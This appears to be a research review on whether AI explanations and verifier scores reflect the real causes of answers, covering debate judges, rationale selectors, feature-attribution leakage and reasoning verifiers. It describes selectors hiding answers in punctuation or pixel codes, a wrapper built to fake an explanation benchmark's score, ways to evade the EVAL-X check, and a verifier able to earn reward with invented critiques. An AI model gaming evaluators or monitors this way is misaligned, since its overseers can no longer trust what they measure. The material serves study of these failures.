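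The cases are more useful together. When all the agents contributed sentences, people read 3.3 sentences on average and answered 73.2% of the four-answer questions correctly, compared with 82.3% when they read the full text, which averaged 18.2 sentences. Knowing the possible answers didn't consistently help the agents, though. When a simple program chose sentences by their similarity to the question, people answered 69.7% correctly, and some of the agents did worse than that.

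### When language models argue each side

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tried the arrangement on 15 real legal cases that had divided appeal court judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty models or model settings acted as judges, each reading the facts and two opposing arguments by different advocates.

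Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random. If an advocate keeps winning whichever side it is on, its arguments must be influencing the verdicts. This happened with every judge. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the more successful one won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. All of these arguments were written to support an assigned conclusion, and they clearly helped cause the decisions.

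It is less clear what in the arguments made the difference. When an advocate model argued against itself, the version that had read a summary of the real lawyers' arguments won more often in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin, so legal content seems to matter somewhat. Two law graduates who compared the arguments agreed with the judge models that GPT-5.1 was the best advocate, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, as the judge models consistently did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their opinions are a rough measure.

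The order of the arguments also affected the decisions, which is hard to defend on legal grounds. Swapping the order changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the highest rate, although it had looked like one of the most independent judges because the choice of advocate affected it so little. When it read an argument only for the side it had initially rejected, it reversed its decision 82% of the time. Suttle and Lillis suspect that it couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones and was deciding partly at random.

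Some systems also give the chooser a hint about which case to prefer. *CRAVE* (2025) describes a fact-checker in which a large language model writes one argument that a claim is true and another that it is false, and a smaller model decides between them. The large model also gives a preliminary verdict, and the system always puts the argument for that verdict first. The smaller model could learn to favour the first argument, and its decision would then depend more on the preliminary verdict than on the content of the arguments.

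A judge that reads a case for each answer may need more than those cases to choose well. In *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5, now a very old model, wrote a justification for each possible answer. A critic then attacked each justification, its author replied, and a judge read the exchanges. On a set of common-sense questions, this gave 79.3% accuracy, against 74.7% for ordinary chain of thought. When the judge read only the justifications, accuracy was 75.0%. On a second set of questions, reading only the justifications gave 76.3%, below the 78.3% for chain of thought. Most of the benefit evidently came from the objections and replies, which would be missing from a report that quoted only the winning justification.

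### What the winning case leaves out

When NILE predicts contradiction, it shows the case for contradiction. It would show the same sentence whether the processor's decision was due to the content of that case, its style, or the weakness of the other cases. The sentence is therefore not evidence for any one of these causes over another.

Suppose the Independent processor gives the following made-up scores in the bicycle race example. To turn the scores into probabilities, the system raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results.

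| Label | Case | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Catching fish is a form of competition | 0.5 | 12% |
| Contradiction | Competing and catching are different actions | 2.0 | 55% |
| Neutral | Competing in a race doesn't imply catching fish | 1.5 | 33% |

Contradiction wins, but neutral would have won with 57% if its case had scored 2.5. The case for contradiction and its score would have been the same. How high the winning case had to score therefore depended on the case for neutral, which the user never sees.

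The Aggregate processor can hide even more, because a losing case can add to the winner's score. It calculates the score for contradiction as

log(e^s + e^r)

where s is the support it finds in the case for contradiction, and r is the evidence against entailment that it finds in the case for entailment. Suppose s is 1.0 and r is 2.0, because the processor finds it absurd to call fishing a form of competition. Contradiction then scores 2.3 and beats neutral on 1.5 and entailment on, say, 0.7. With only the 1.0 from its own case, it would have lost to neutral. The user sees the sentence about competing and catching being different actions, but the bad argument for entailment decided the matter.

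To report this decision fully, the system would have to show all three cases and add something like this:

Contradiction scored 2.3, neutral 1.5 and entailment 0.7. The case for contradiction contributed only 1.0, which alone would have left it below neutral. Contradiction scored highest because the claim that catching fish is a form of competition counted heavily against entailment.

That is still readable with three labels. With twenty, the system could show only the winning case, the runner-up and any other case whose removal would have changed the result.

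This fuller explanation would accurately describe how the scores produced the decision, but it wouldn't explain the scores. The processor might have given the case for entailment an r of 2.0 because the claim is absurd, or because it has learned that GPT-2 tends to write "is a form of" in weak explanations. To find out, someone would have to test the same claim in different words and a sensible claim in the original wording, and see which change affected the score.

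## What goes wrong when the part that selects the evidence knows the answer?

Some systems explain an answer by showing an excerpt from the input, such as three sentences from a long review. Many use the two-network design of Lei and colleagues, in which a selector reads the whole input and picks a few words, sentences or pixels, and a predictor gives the answer from that selection alone. The predictor can't have used a sentence it never received, which makes this design look safer than asking a model for its reasons. But the selector has read the whole input, and it can influence the answer through which words it picks as well as through what those words mean.

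Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, train such a pair with an objective called the information bottleneck. Let X be the full text, Z the selection and Y the correct answer. Training tries to minimise

I(X; Z) − β × I(Z; Y)

where I(X; Z) is the mutual information between the text and the selection, meaning how much the selection reduces uncertainty about the rest of the text. I(Z; Y) is how much it reduces uncertainty about the answer. The selector should therefore keep what is informative about the answer and discard the rest, and β sets how much text it may keep in exchange for a better prediction.

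Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for real documents, so Paranjape and colleagues minimise the sum of two terms. The first is the predictor's error, and the second grows as the selector's probability of picking each sentence departs from a target, which would be 10% if people usually mark a tenth of a document as evidence. On film reviews, the predictor scored 84.0 from the selected sentences, against 91.0 for a model that read everything. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the scores were much closer, at 65.2 and 65.6.

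Neither penalty depends on whether the selector picks a sentence for its content or as a signal to the predictor.

The answer can reach the selector in three ways:

- **Labels only in training.** The selector learns from correct answers but receives only the input when in use, as in Paranjape and colleagues' system. It can still work out an answer from the input and signal it to the predictor.
- **The true label in use.** The selector receives the correct answer to the example it is explaining, which can happen when researchers test an explanation method on labelled data. Its selection can then reveal things about the answer that nobody could learn from the input.
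- **The model's own prediction in use.** The model decides, and the selector looks for features that support the decision. The selection can't add anything to what the input shows about the truth, but it can hide the grounds for doubt.

When the selector receives a label in use, true or predicted, the excerpt is a conditional bottleneck: a narrow channel whose content the selector chooses with an answer in view. (The class-wise selectors of Chang and colleagues, which look for evidence for an assigned class, are another example.)

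### A code made of punctuation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, describe a simple way to cheat. A selector for film reviews could output a full stop when it classifies a review as positive and a comma when it classifies it as negative. The predictor, which trains alongside it, learns the code and recovers the selector's verdict every time. Almost any review contains both marks, so the comma is no evidence about the film, and the predictor relies entirely on which mark the selector picked.

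Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this into a definition. Let v be the positions that the selector picks and a the values it finds there. The explanation is encoding if, for some selections that actually occur,

P(Y | values a at v, and the selector picked v) ≠ P(Y | values a at v)

For the comma, the right-hand side is about 50% accurate, while the left-hand side is as accurate as the selector's own judgement. Puli and colleagues also imagine a selector that shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a cold is likely. Neither fact bears on the diagnosis, but a predictor can infer the diagnosis from which one is shown.

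Training can produce such codes without anyone intending it. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained an existing system called L2X to classify handwritten digits from a single pixel per image, and it was right 96.0% of the time. No single pixel contains that much information about a digit, so the selector must have recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position. Jethani and colleagues prove that when the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many positions as classes, one position is enough to encode the label perfectly. An objective that rewards short selections will then favour the code over a selection of real evidence.

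In one sense the pixel is a faithful explanation, because it is the predictor's only input. But the recognition happened in the selector, and the pixel doesn't show how the selector did it.

### Scoring a selection with random masks

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden, whatever the input contains. The pattern of hidden features therefore contains no information about the label, and EVAL-X can learn only from the values that remain. Their own explanation method, REAL-X, trains its predictor in the same way and then trains a selector to help that predictor with as few features as possible.

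| System | Accuracy on digits with its own predictor | Accuracy when EVAL-X reads the same selections |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE, another earlier system | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is barely better than guessing. Two radiologists also ranked four systems by whether their selections from 50 chest X-rays showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 and L2X had 3.57.

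A designer who knows about EVAL-X can still evade it. Hsia and colleagues took a film-review classifier's predicted label and picked the words in the review that were most typical of that label, measured by how much more often they occurred in training reviews with that label than in the others. They used no other information about the classifier. EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time with ten words per review and 92.4% with a hundred, compared with 92.5% for the classifier. Hsia and colleagues count a drop of more than ten points as detection, so EVAL-X did not detect the scheme.

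I(Z; Y) would also be high for these words, because words typical of positive reviews are evidence that a review is positive. But the scheme would have picked the same words whatever had led the classifier to its answer, so a high EVAL-X score doesn't show that an excerpt explains an answer.

In another, cruder scheme, someone with access to EVAL-X searches a review for any single word that makes EVAL-X output the desired label. The score then equals the classifier's accuracy, even if the word is only weakly associated with the label.

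Other popular tests have similar problems. One, comprehensiveness, measures how far a model's confidence falls when a program deletes the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues wrapped a model in software that detects deletions and then reports very low confidence. The predictions and highlights for ordinary film reviews stayed the same, but the score for randomly chosen highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65. Without the wrapper, the best genuine highlighting method scored 0.38.

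### When the explainer receives the true label

Many widely used tools give every feature a score, and the user looks at the highest-scoring few per cent. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) calls such a tool class-dependent if its scores for the same input can change with the class it is explaining. Three of the best-known tools are class-dependent. SHAP averages how much a feature changes the probability of the class when the tool adds it to different combinations of other features. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's predictions on altered copies of the input. Grad-CAM works on image networks and highlights the regions to which the score for the class is most sensitive.

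A made-up example shows how the true label can leak. Half of a hospital's patients report chest pain and half deny it. The hospital later readmits 75% of those who report it and 25% of those who deny it. An explainer can show only one item from each record, either the line about chest pain or the uninformative admission date. It receives the true label, which is whether the patient was readmitted, and shows the chest-pain line only when that line supports the label.

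| Chest pain | True outcome | Share of patients | Item shown | Probability of true outcome, given the record | Probability of true outcome, given the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Readmitted | 37.5% | Chest-pain line | 75% | 75% |
| Reports | Not readmitted | 12.5% | Date | 25% | 50% |
| Denies | Readmitted | 12.5% | Date | 25% | 50% |
| Denies | Not readmitted | 37.5% | Chest-pain line | 75% | 75% |

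The single items give the true outcome an average probability of 69%, compared with 62.5% for the full records. The average log-probability, a more common measure, improves from −0.56 to −0.39. The items seem to predict better than the records they come from only because the explainer hides the chest-pain line whenever it points to the wrong outcome. Someone who knew this rule could predict even better, because a displayed denial of chest pain would mean that the hospital certainly didn't readmit the patient.

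Jethani and colleagues prove three results about this problem. Here, x_S is the set of features that the tool selects, y is the true label and ŷ is the model's prediction.

1. **With the true label, an excerpt can seem to predict better than the whole input.** For some class-dependent method and some data, E[log P(y | x_S)] > E[log P(y | x)], where S depends on x and y.
2. **If the selection depends only on the input, this can't happen on average.** For every such method, E[log P(y | x_S)] ≤ E[log P(y | x)]. The proof uses the data-processing inequality, which states that processing an input can't add information about the label.
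3. **With the predicted label, individual explanations can still exaggerate.** Since ŷ depends only on x, the average is safe. But for some methods and some inputs, P(ŷ | x_S) > P(ŷ | x).

The positive results show that SHAP and LIME can exaggerate, but not that they always do. Jethani and colleagues illustrate the danger with a patient whose discharge summary implies a 55% risk of readmission and includes the words "denies chest pain". If the explanation leaves out "denies", the risk may appear to be 80%.

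In their example for the predicted label, a doctor starting a shift has time to read only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes. The model predicts a 52% risk of death. If the highlights support only that prediction, the doctor may miss facts that point to a lower risk and would have affected the patient's care.

As an alternative, Jethani and colleagues propose distribution-aware methods, which try to preserve the probabilities of all the classes. Their version of SHAP, called SHAP-KL, values a set of features by

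v(S) = −KL(P(y | x) ‖ P(y | x_S)) = −Σ P(y | x) × log[P(y | x) / P(y | x_S)]

where the sum runs over the possible labels. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the excerpt implies the same probabilities as the full input, and positive otherwise. In the discharge example, an excerpt that turns 55% into 80% has a divergence of 0.16. An excerpt that includes "denies" and keeps the risk at 55% has a divergence of zero. SHAP-KL scores each feature by how much it improves v on average when added to different sets of other features, so "denies" can score highly even though it lowers the risk.

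They tested ten methods on heart recordings, retinal images and hospital discharge summaries. When the seven class-dependent methods received the true label, many of them picked a few top features that gave better predictions than the full input on all three datasets. SHAP-KL and a faster version, FastSHAP-KL, generally didn't. Each slightly outperformed the full input on one dataset, but the second result rules out leakage in those cases, so the difference must be estimation error. The class-dependent methods outperformed the full input by more, which suggests that most of their advantage came from leakage.

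When the class-dependent methods received the model's prediction instead, the gap in scores was much smaller. The scores below are log-probabilities of the true label, averaged over excerpts of every size, so values closer to zero are better.

| Method | Heart recordings | Retinal images | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
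| Grad-CAM | −0.069 | −1.988 | not tested |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| REAL-X | −0.068 | −1.879 | training failed |

So there is a strong case against giving an explainer the true label, but only mixed evidence that SHAP-KL beats ordinary SHAP when neither is given that label. Jethani and colleagues also consider class-dependent tools legitimate when the class stays fixed, such as when finding which parts of a molecule make it more likely to stop bacteria growing. For other uses, they advise reading the explanation for every class, though they doubt that users will have the patience.

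These scores measure how well excerpts predict patients' outcomes, and a model may have reached its prediction in some other way. Puli and colleagues point out that explaining a model requires scoring excerpts against the model's outputs instead of the true labels. Even then, a high score would show only that the excerpt predicts the output, which a feature can do just by occurring alongside the real cause.

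### Features that decide which other features matter

A selector can also leave out something that affected its own choice. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is warmer. Temperature is a "switch" feature, which matters every day because it determines which sales figures count.

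Many selector-predictor systems replace hidden features with zero. If the selector hides the temperature only on warm days, the predictor can learn that a temperature of zero means "warm". The system loses no accuracy and gets a shorter explanation, but the explanation omits the temperature on every warm day.

Ellinson and colleagues' system, also called Hide&Seek, replaces hidden values with random ones from the data, so a hidden temperature still looks like an ordinary temperature. It also hides features partially, by mixing the real value with the random one, which lets the selector and predictor train together efficiently. In three artificial tasks with a switch that mattered in every example, Hide&Seek typically identified the switch 100% of the time, while INVASE did so about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%. REAL-X also scored 100%, but took 76 seconds to run, compared with five for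 Hide&Seek.

The theoretical guarantee against leakage requires random values that fit the visible ones. Hide&Seek draws each value independently, so it could produce a freezing day with very high iced tea sales, and a predictor might learn to use such oddities to tell which values were hidden. Ellinson and colleagues saw no sign of this in artificial data with strongly correlated features, where Hide&Seek still found the switch more than 99.4% of the time. However, avoiding leakage doesn't guarantee a good selection. On real credit-card records with labels from known formulas, between 28% and 39% of the features Hide&Seek picked in the switch tasks were irrelevant.

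REAL-X did well in these tests partly because it could pick as many features as it needed. Puli and colleagues allowed it only one, using images made of four patches in which the colour of one patch determined which of two animal pictures supplied the label. REAL-X always showed the relevant animal and left out the colour, so users would see a dog without learning why that picture counted and the other didn't. A strict limit on the number of features can therefore cause encoding even in a method designed to prevent it.

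Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, prove that a selector avoids leakage only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values it selects. Their method, SUWR, meets this condition by choosing features in rounds. It starts with no information about the input, reveals one or more features, and uses only what it has revealed to decide what to reveal next. It never removes a feature, so the final selection includes every value that influenced the selector. At the café, SUWR would have to reveal the temperature before it could choose iced coffee because of the heat.

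Language models can also leave out the text that determines which evidence matters. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3, a model from Meta, short film reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film. A second sentence either ended the review or told the reader to swap the adjectives. The prompt asked for the review's sentiment and all the words Llama 3 had used to determine it. If the day was "resplendent" and the film "hollow", Llama 3 picked "hollow" when the second sentence ended the review and "resplendent" when it swapped the adjectives. In more than 70% of the data, it picked the right adjective but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective applied to the film.

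This is more direct evidence about causes than the excerpt scores, because changing the second sentence changed which adjective Llama 3 picked. The second sentence clearly influenced the explanation, but the explanation gave the impression that only the adjective mattered.

### Sentences that give the answer away

An explanation in the model's own words can leak an answer by repeating it. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) quotes a question about what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, with the options "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". One model's explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". An observer could choose "exhaustion" from that sentence without reading the question.

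Hase and colleagues don't consider this a fault in itself, since most good explanations make their conclusion obvious. They estimate that people's explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time for common-sense questions like this one. Their figure for sentence pairs matches the 97% Camburu and colleagues had found. But leakage makes it hard to tell whether the rest of an explanation is informative.

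Their measure, leakage-adjusted simulatability or LAS, uses another model as the observer. The observer tries to predict the first model's output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If it succeeds with the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. For the leaking and non-leaking groups separately, Hase and colleagues calculate

gain = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

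LAS = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

For example, if 900 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 10 points, while 100 don't leak and lower it by 4, the overall gain is 8.6 points. LAS is only 3 because it weights the two groups equally, so the drop in the smaller group isn't obscured by the gain in the larger one.

Hase and colleagues compared four designs, all using the same type of network.

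| Design | Does the writer of the explanation receive an answer? | LAS, common-sense questions | LAS, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation for each answer, then a choice | Yes, each option in turn | 10.3 | 6.7 |
| Explanation first, then the answer | No | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| One network for both tasks, explaining its own answer | Yes | −1.3 | 4.3 |
| One network for both tasks, explaining from the input alone | No | −7.1 | −15.8 |

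People's explanations scored 14.7 and 4.3. Some margins of error are several points wide, but in both kinds of system, explanations written with an answer in view scored higher.

Three of the researchers also played the observer for 600 examples. Their judgments mostly matched the model's on which explanations leaked the answer, but matched less well on which ones helped (a correlation of 0.29). When crowd workers rated explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. An explanation's LAS score had little relation to its rating. People may therefore favor explanations more for leaking the answer than for being informative.

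LAS identifies explanations that reflect how a model really behaves, as Hase and colleagues hoped, but only in a limited sense, because the observer predicts the model's output on the same question that the explanation is about. A good argument for "exhaustion" helps the observer predict "exhaustion" however the model reached that answer. That could explain why seeing the answer raised the scores, because a writer who knows which answer to support can write a more helpful argument for it.

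## What does a verifier's score show when it ranks answers with their reasoning?

Hase and colleagues scored explanations to study them, but a system can also use scores to choose its answer. A generator writes several solutions to a problem, each with reasoning and an answer. A verifier scores every solution, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Researchers call this reranking, or best-of-n selection when there are n solutions. The generator may have reasoned from the problem to the answer, but the verifier's input usually includes the answer when it scores the reasoning.

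The usual form of the method goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The OpenAI team used versions of GPT-3 and a new set of 8,500 school maths problems, GSM8K.

1. The generator trains briefly on problems with worked solutions.
2. It writes 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labels each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone.
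3. The verifier trains on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is right.
4. For a new problem, the generator writes 100 solutions and the system returns the one that the verifier scores highest.

A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. But a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning is also labeled "right", so the verifier isn't trained to tell it from a sound one. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a small verifier worked well with a large generator. They suspect that verifiers often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking solutions thoroughly.

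### Answers, steps and critiques

Cobbe and colleagues' verifier is an outcome verifier, because it learns only from final answers. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes outcome verifiers from process verifiers, which learn from labels on single steps, and from generative verifiers, which write an assessment and give a score.

Step labels can come from people or from a program. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes PRM800K, a dataset of human judgments, and Math-Shepherd, a cheaper method that labels a step by whether a model continuing from it can reach the right answer. A mistaken step can get a good label from Math-Shepherd if the model later recovers, so these labels still depend on the outcome.

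*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts an experiment in which a verifier trained on human step labels picked correct solutions more often than one trained on final answers. However, according to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), step verifiers often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps, partly because correct steps can outnumber incorrect ones in their training data, even in wrong solutions. The verifier in *PRISM* (2026) marks each step +1, 0 or −1, but it also receives the proposed answer, which could influence the marks.

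A generative verifier gives reasons for its score, and those reasons can be false even when the score is right. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list the faults in a mathematical proof and then score the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward was

1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is the verifier's score and s is an expert's. The verifier could therefore earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the flaws. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained another model to check whether the listed faults existed and justified the score, and they made the reward depend on this check too. The average quality of the critiques, as rated by the checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The scores were exactly as accurate as before. An accurate score is therefore weak evidence that the criticism printed above it is accurate.

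For the hardest problems, their system starts with 64 proofs, writes 64 critiques of each, and revises the best-scoring proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passes all 64 checks. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate math competition.

Other recent verifiers compare two solutions at a time. *V1* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy on hard problems rose from 40.2% with a single attempt to 63.9% when it compared its own solutions in pairs. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to write out its reasoning and then rate both solutions from 0 to 10. It can rate both low, in which case the system generates more solutions. A majority vote can't reject the solutions this way when most of them share the same mistake.

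### Scoring the reasoning backwards

A verifier normally estimates how probable it is that an answer is right, given the reasoning. It can also work in reverse and estimate how probable the reasoning is, given the answer. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(A | Q, R) = P(R | Q, A) × P(A | Q) / P(R | Q)

For a given piece of reasoning, P(R | Q) is the same for every answer, so P(A | Q, R) is proportional to P(R | Q, A) × P(A | Q).

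In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) quotes a GSM8K problem in which firefighters want to raise $6,300 and have raised $2,100 in the first three hours. At the same rate, how many hours will they need in total? The right answer is 9, but a small model answered 6, the number of hours remaining, in all 32 of its attempts.

Suppose 6 and 9 are the only candidates, and a scoring model gives 9 a probability of 20% before it reads any reasoning. This figure and those below are made up.

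| Reasoning | Probability given the answer 9 | Probability given the answer 6 | Likelihood ratio for 9 | Probability of 9 after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They raise 2100 / 3 = 700 dollars an hour." | 1% | 1% | 1 | 20% |
| "At 700 dollars an hour, 6300 dollars takes 6300 / 700 hours." | 0.2% | 0.01% | 20 | 83% |

Given the answer 9, the sentence about the hourly rate is five times as probable as the sentence about 6,300 dollars. But it isn't evidence for 9, because it is just as probable given the answer 6. The sentence about 6,300 dollars is evidence for 9 because, although it is improbable given 9, it is far less probable given 6.

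Reranking complicates this because each candidate has its own reasoning as well as its own answer, so P(R | Q) differs between candidates and no longer cancels out. A system that ranks candidates by P(R | Q, A) alone will tend to favour reasoning that is easy to predict whatever the answer, like the sentence about the hourly rate. It could correct for this by also scoring each candidate's reasoning under the rival answers.

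### Korman's inverse model

Korman started with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, and trained it by rewarding correct answers until it stopped improving. A copy of this model then became the "inverse model", which learned to produce the original's reasoning from the problem and the answer. (Whether reasoning drawn exactly from that distribution would explain the answer is a separate question from whether it can help to rank answers.)

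The two tasks were GSM8K and Countdown, in which the solver combines four numbers to reach a target. For example, 75, 7, 7 and 4 make 244 as 4 × ((75 − 7) − 7).

Korman first trained the inverse model only to give a high probability to the reasoning from successful attempts. The model tended to ignore the answer, and some of the reasoning it wrote led to a wrong answer. Korman thinks this probably happened because the reasoning is so much longer than the answer. An inverse model that ignores the answer can't be used to compare answers, because it gives the same reasoning the same probability under every answer, so every likelihood ratio is one.

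Korman therefore added a contrastive term, a penalty based on the difference between good and bad attempts. The original model attempted each problem 32 times, and Korman kept the problems with at least one right and one wrong attempt. Let ℓ₊ be the average log-probability per token that the inverse model gives to the reasoning from right attempts, and ℓ₋ the same average for wrong attempts. The penalty is

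max(1 − (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋), 0)

If ℓ₊ is −0.5 and ℓ₋ is −0.8, the gap is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.7. The penalty is zero once the gap reaches 1.

To use the inverse model as a verifier, the system gives it a candidate's answer and calculates

score = log P(R | Q, A) / (number of tokens in R + 1)

where the extra 1 is for the marker that ends the reasoning. Without the division, long reasoning would score badly just for being long. The system doesn't need to know the correct answer, because it scores each piece of reasoning with the answer that the generator gave.

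Korman tested several ways of choosing among 32 attempts, using only problems with both right and wrong attempts among them.

| Method of choosing | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse model's score | 96.9% | 76.5% |
| Majority vote | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Shortest reasoning | 86.9% | 69.9% |
| Generator's own confidence | 75.7% | 63.1% |
| Random choice | 56.1% | 63.8% |

The rise from 75.3% to 96.9% on Countdown is large. The GSM8K difference is within the margin of error, and it combines a gain over voting on some problems with a loss on others. When right attempts were in the minority, the inverse model chose correctly 38.3% of the time, compared with 19.3% for voting. When they were in the majority, it chose correctly 92.7% of the time, compared with 99.7% for voting.

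Countdown is an unusually favourable task for scoring by reversal. Its answers are complete expressions, which, as Korman points out, expose most of the solution, whereas a GSM8K answer is a single number. A Countdown answer is also easy to check without any reasoning, by doing the arithmetic and checking that each number appears once. Even picking the shortest reasoning achieved more than half of the improvement over voting.

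It is also unclear how much the reversal itself helped. The contrastive term uses labels for right and wrong attempts, which an ordinary outcome verifier also learns from. Korman compared the inverse model with voting and simple rules, but not with an ordinary verifier trained on the same attempts. With only one tiny model and two tasks tested, I think the Countdown result shows that the method can work, but not yet that it beats the alternatives.

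Korman mainly used the inverse model for training. The inverse model wrote one piece of reasoning for each of 40,000 new Countdown problems, given the correct answer. Korman kept the reasoning from which the original model could reach the correct answer, and trained the original model on it. On hard problems, which the original model had solved at most a quarter of the time, its single-attempt success rate rose from 8% to 19%. Training on its own successful attempts gave 13%, and further reinforcement learning gave 23%. The retrained model answers questions without the inverse model, so this improvement is not evidence that the inverse model's scores identify good reasoning.

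### Do verifiers use the reasoning or only the answer?

A verifier could ignore the reasoning and judge only whether the answer looks right, which may be easier. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that judging a chain of reasoning typically takes more ability than judging a final answer, because the judge has to check many steps.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) hid or swapped parts of verifiers' input to test what the verifiers use. In one experiment, a small Llama model wrote eight solutions to each problem in four maths datasets, and a verifier chose one. The table shows the average accuracy of the chosen solutions.

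| What the verifier received | Outcome verifier | Step verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Solution without the question | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Full solution with a different question | 24.0% | 23.2% |

Without a verifier, the model's accuracy was 24.8%. The outcome verifier therefore added 10.4 points with the full solution and 7.8 points with only the first half, before the solution reached its answer. It can't have been judging the answer alone. (*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, from 2026, hides the answer for another purpose, to see whether a verifier can recover it from the reasoning.)

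Removing the question made so little difference that Xu and colleagues conclude verifiers mostly check whether a solution is coherent, not whether it solves the problem. That conclusion may be too strong, because a solution usually repeats the important numbers from its question, and a verifier can often infer the question from them. When the question didn't match the solution, using the verifiers gave slightly worse results than using no verifier, so they evidently compare the two when they can.

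A verifier that uses the reasoning may still give more weight to the conclusion. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions to difficult physics questions and marked the first false step in each flawed one. Eight language models then looked for errors, with or without a trusted reference answer. The reference answer raised their balanced accuracy, which weights sound and flawed solutions equally, from 0.637 to 0.796. With it, the models caught 30 percentage points more of the flawed solutions that had wrong answers, but there was no evidence that they got better at catching flawed solutions with correct answers.

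Yeadon and colleagues then kept the reasoning fixed and changed only the reference answer, so any change in the models' judgments had to come from that answer. When they replaced the true answer with the solution's own wrong answer, the share of solutions that the models flagged fell by 66 percentage points, to well below the share they flagged when given no reference answer.

Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, kept the endpoints fixed instead. Their verifiers scored written accounts of where an object was at each stage of a simple video, such as one of an object moving under shuffled cups. When the wrong account started with the object under the wrong cup, the verifiers that passed the preliminary checks scored the right account higher 85% to 96% of the time. When both accounts began and ended correctly and differed only in between, that figure fell to 46% to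 58%, about chance.

The verifiers could do better if they wrote out their reasoning before choosing. Weng and Huang made pairs of videos with the same two candidate accounts, each correct for only one of the videos, and counted a success only if the verifier chose correctly for both. Writing out the reasoning raised the success rates of three of the four models from 5–9% to 70–100%. The fourth reached only 25%, the rate expected from guessing. On natural videos, where a model first has to find the relevant event, writing out the reasoning did not significantly improve results. A verifier's score on one kind of wrong candidate therefore does not reliably predict whether it will notice another kind.

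### The system's choice and the generator's choice

Suppose a system returns 9 for the firefighters' problem because a solution ending in 9 scored 0.92, while the best solution ending in 6 scored 0.71. The score is a cause of the system's choice, because the system would have returned 6 if the solution ending in 9 had scored 0.70. The reasoning is also a cause, to the extent that it affected the score.

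None of this explains why the generator wrote 9, because the generator had finished before the verifier scored anything. A verifier that receives only the text gives identical solutions the same score, whether the generator worked the answer out, remembered it or picked it up from a hint in the prompt.

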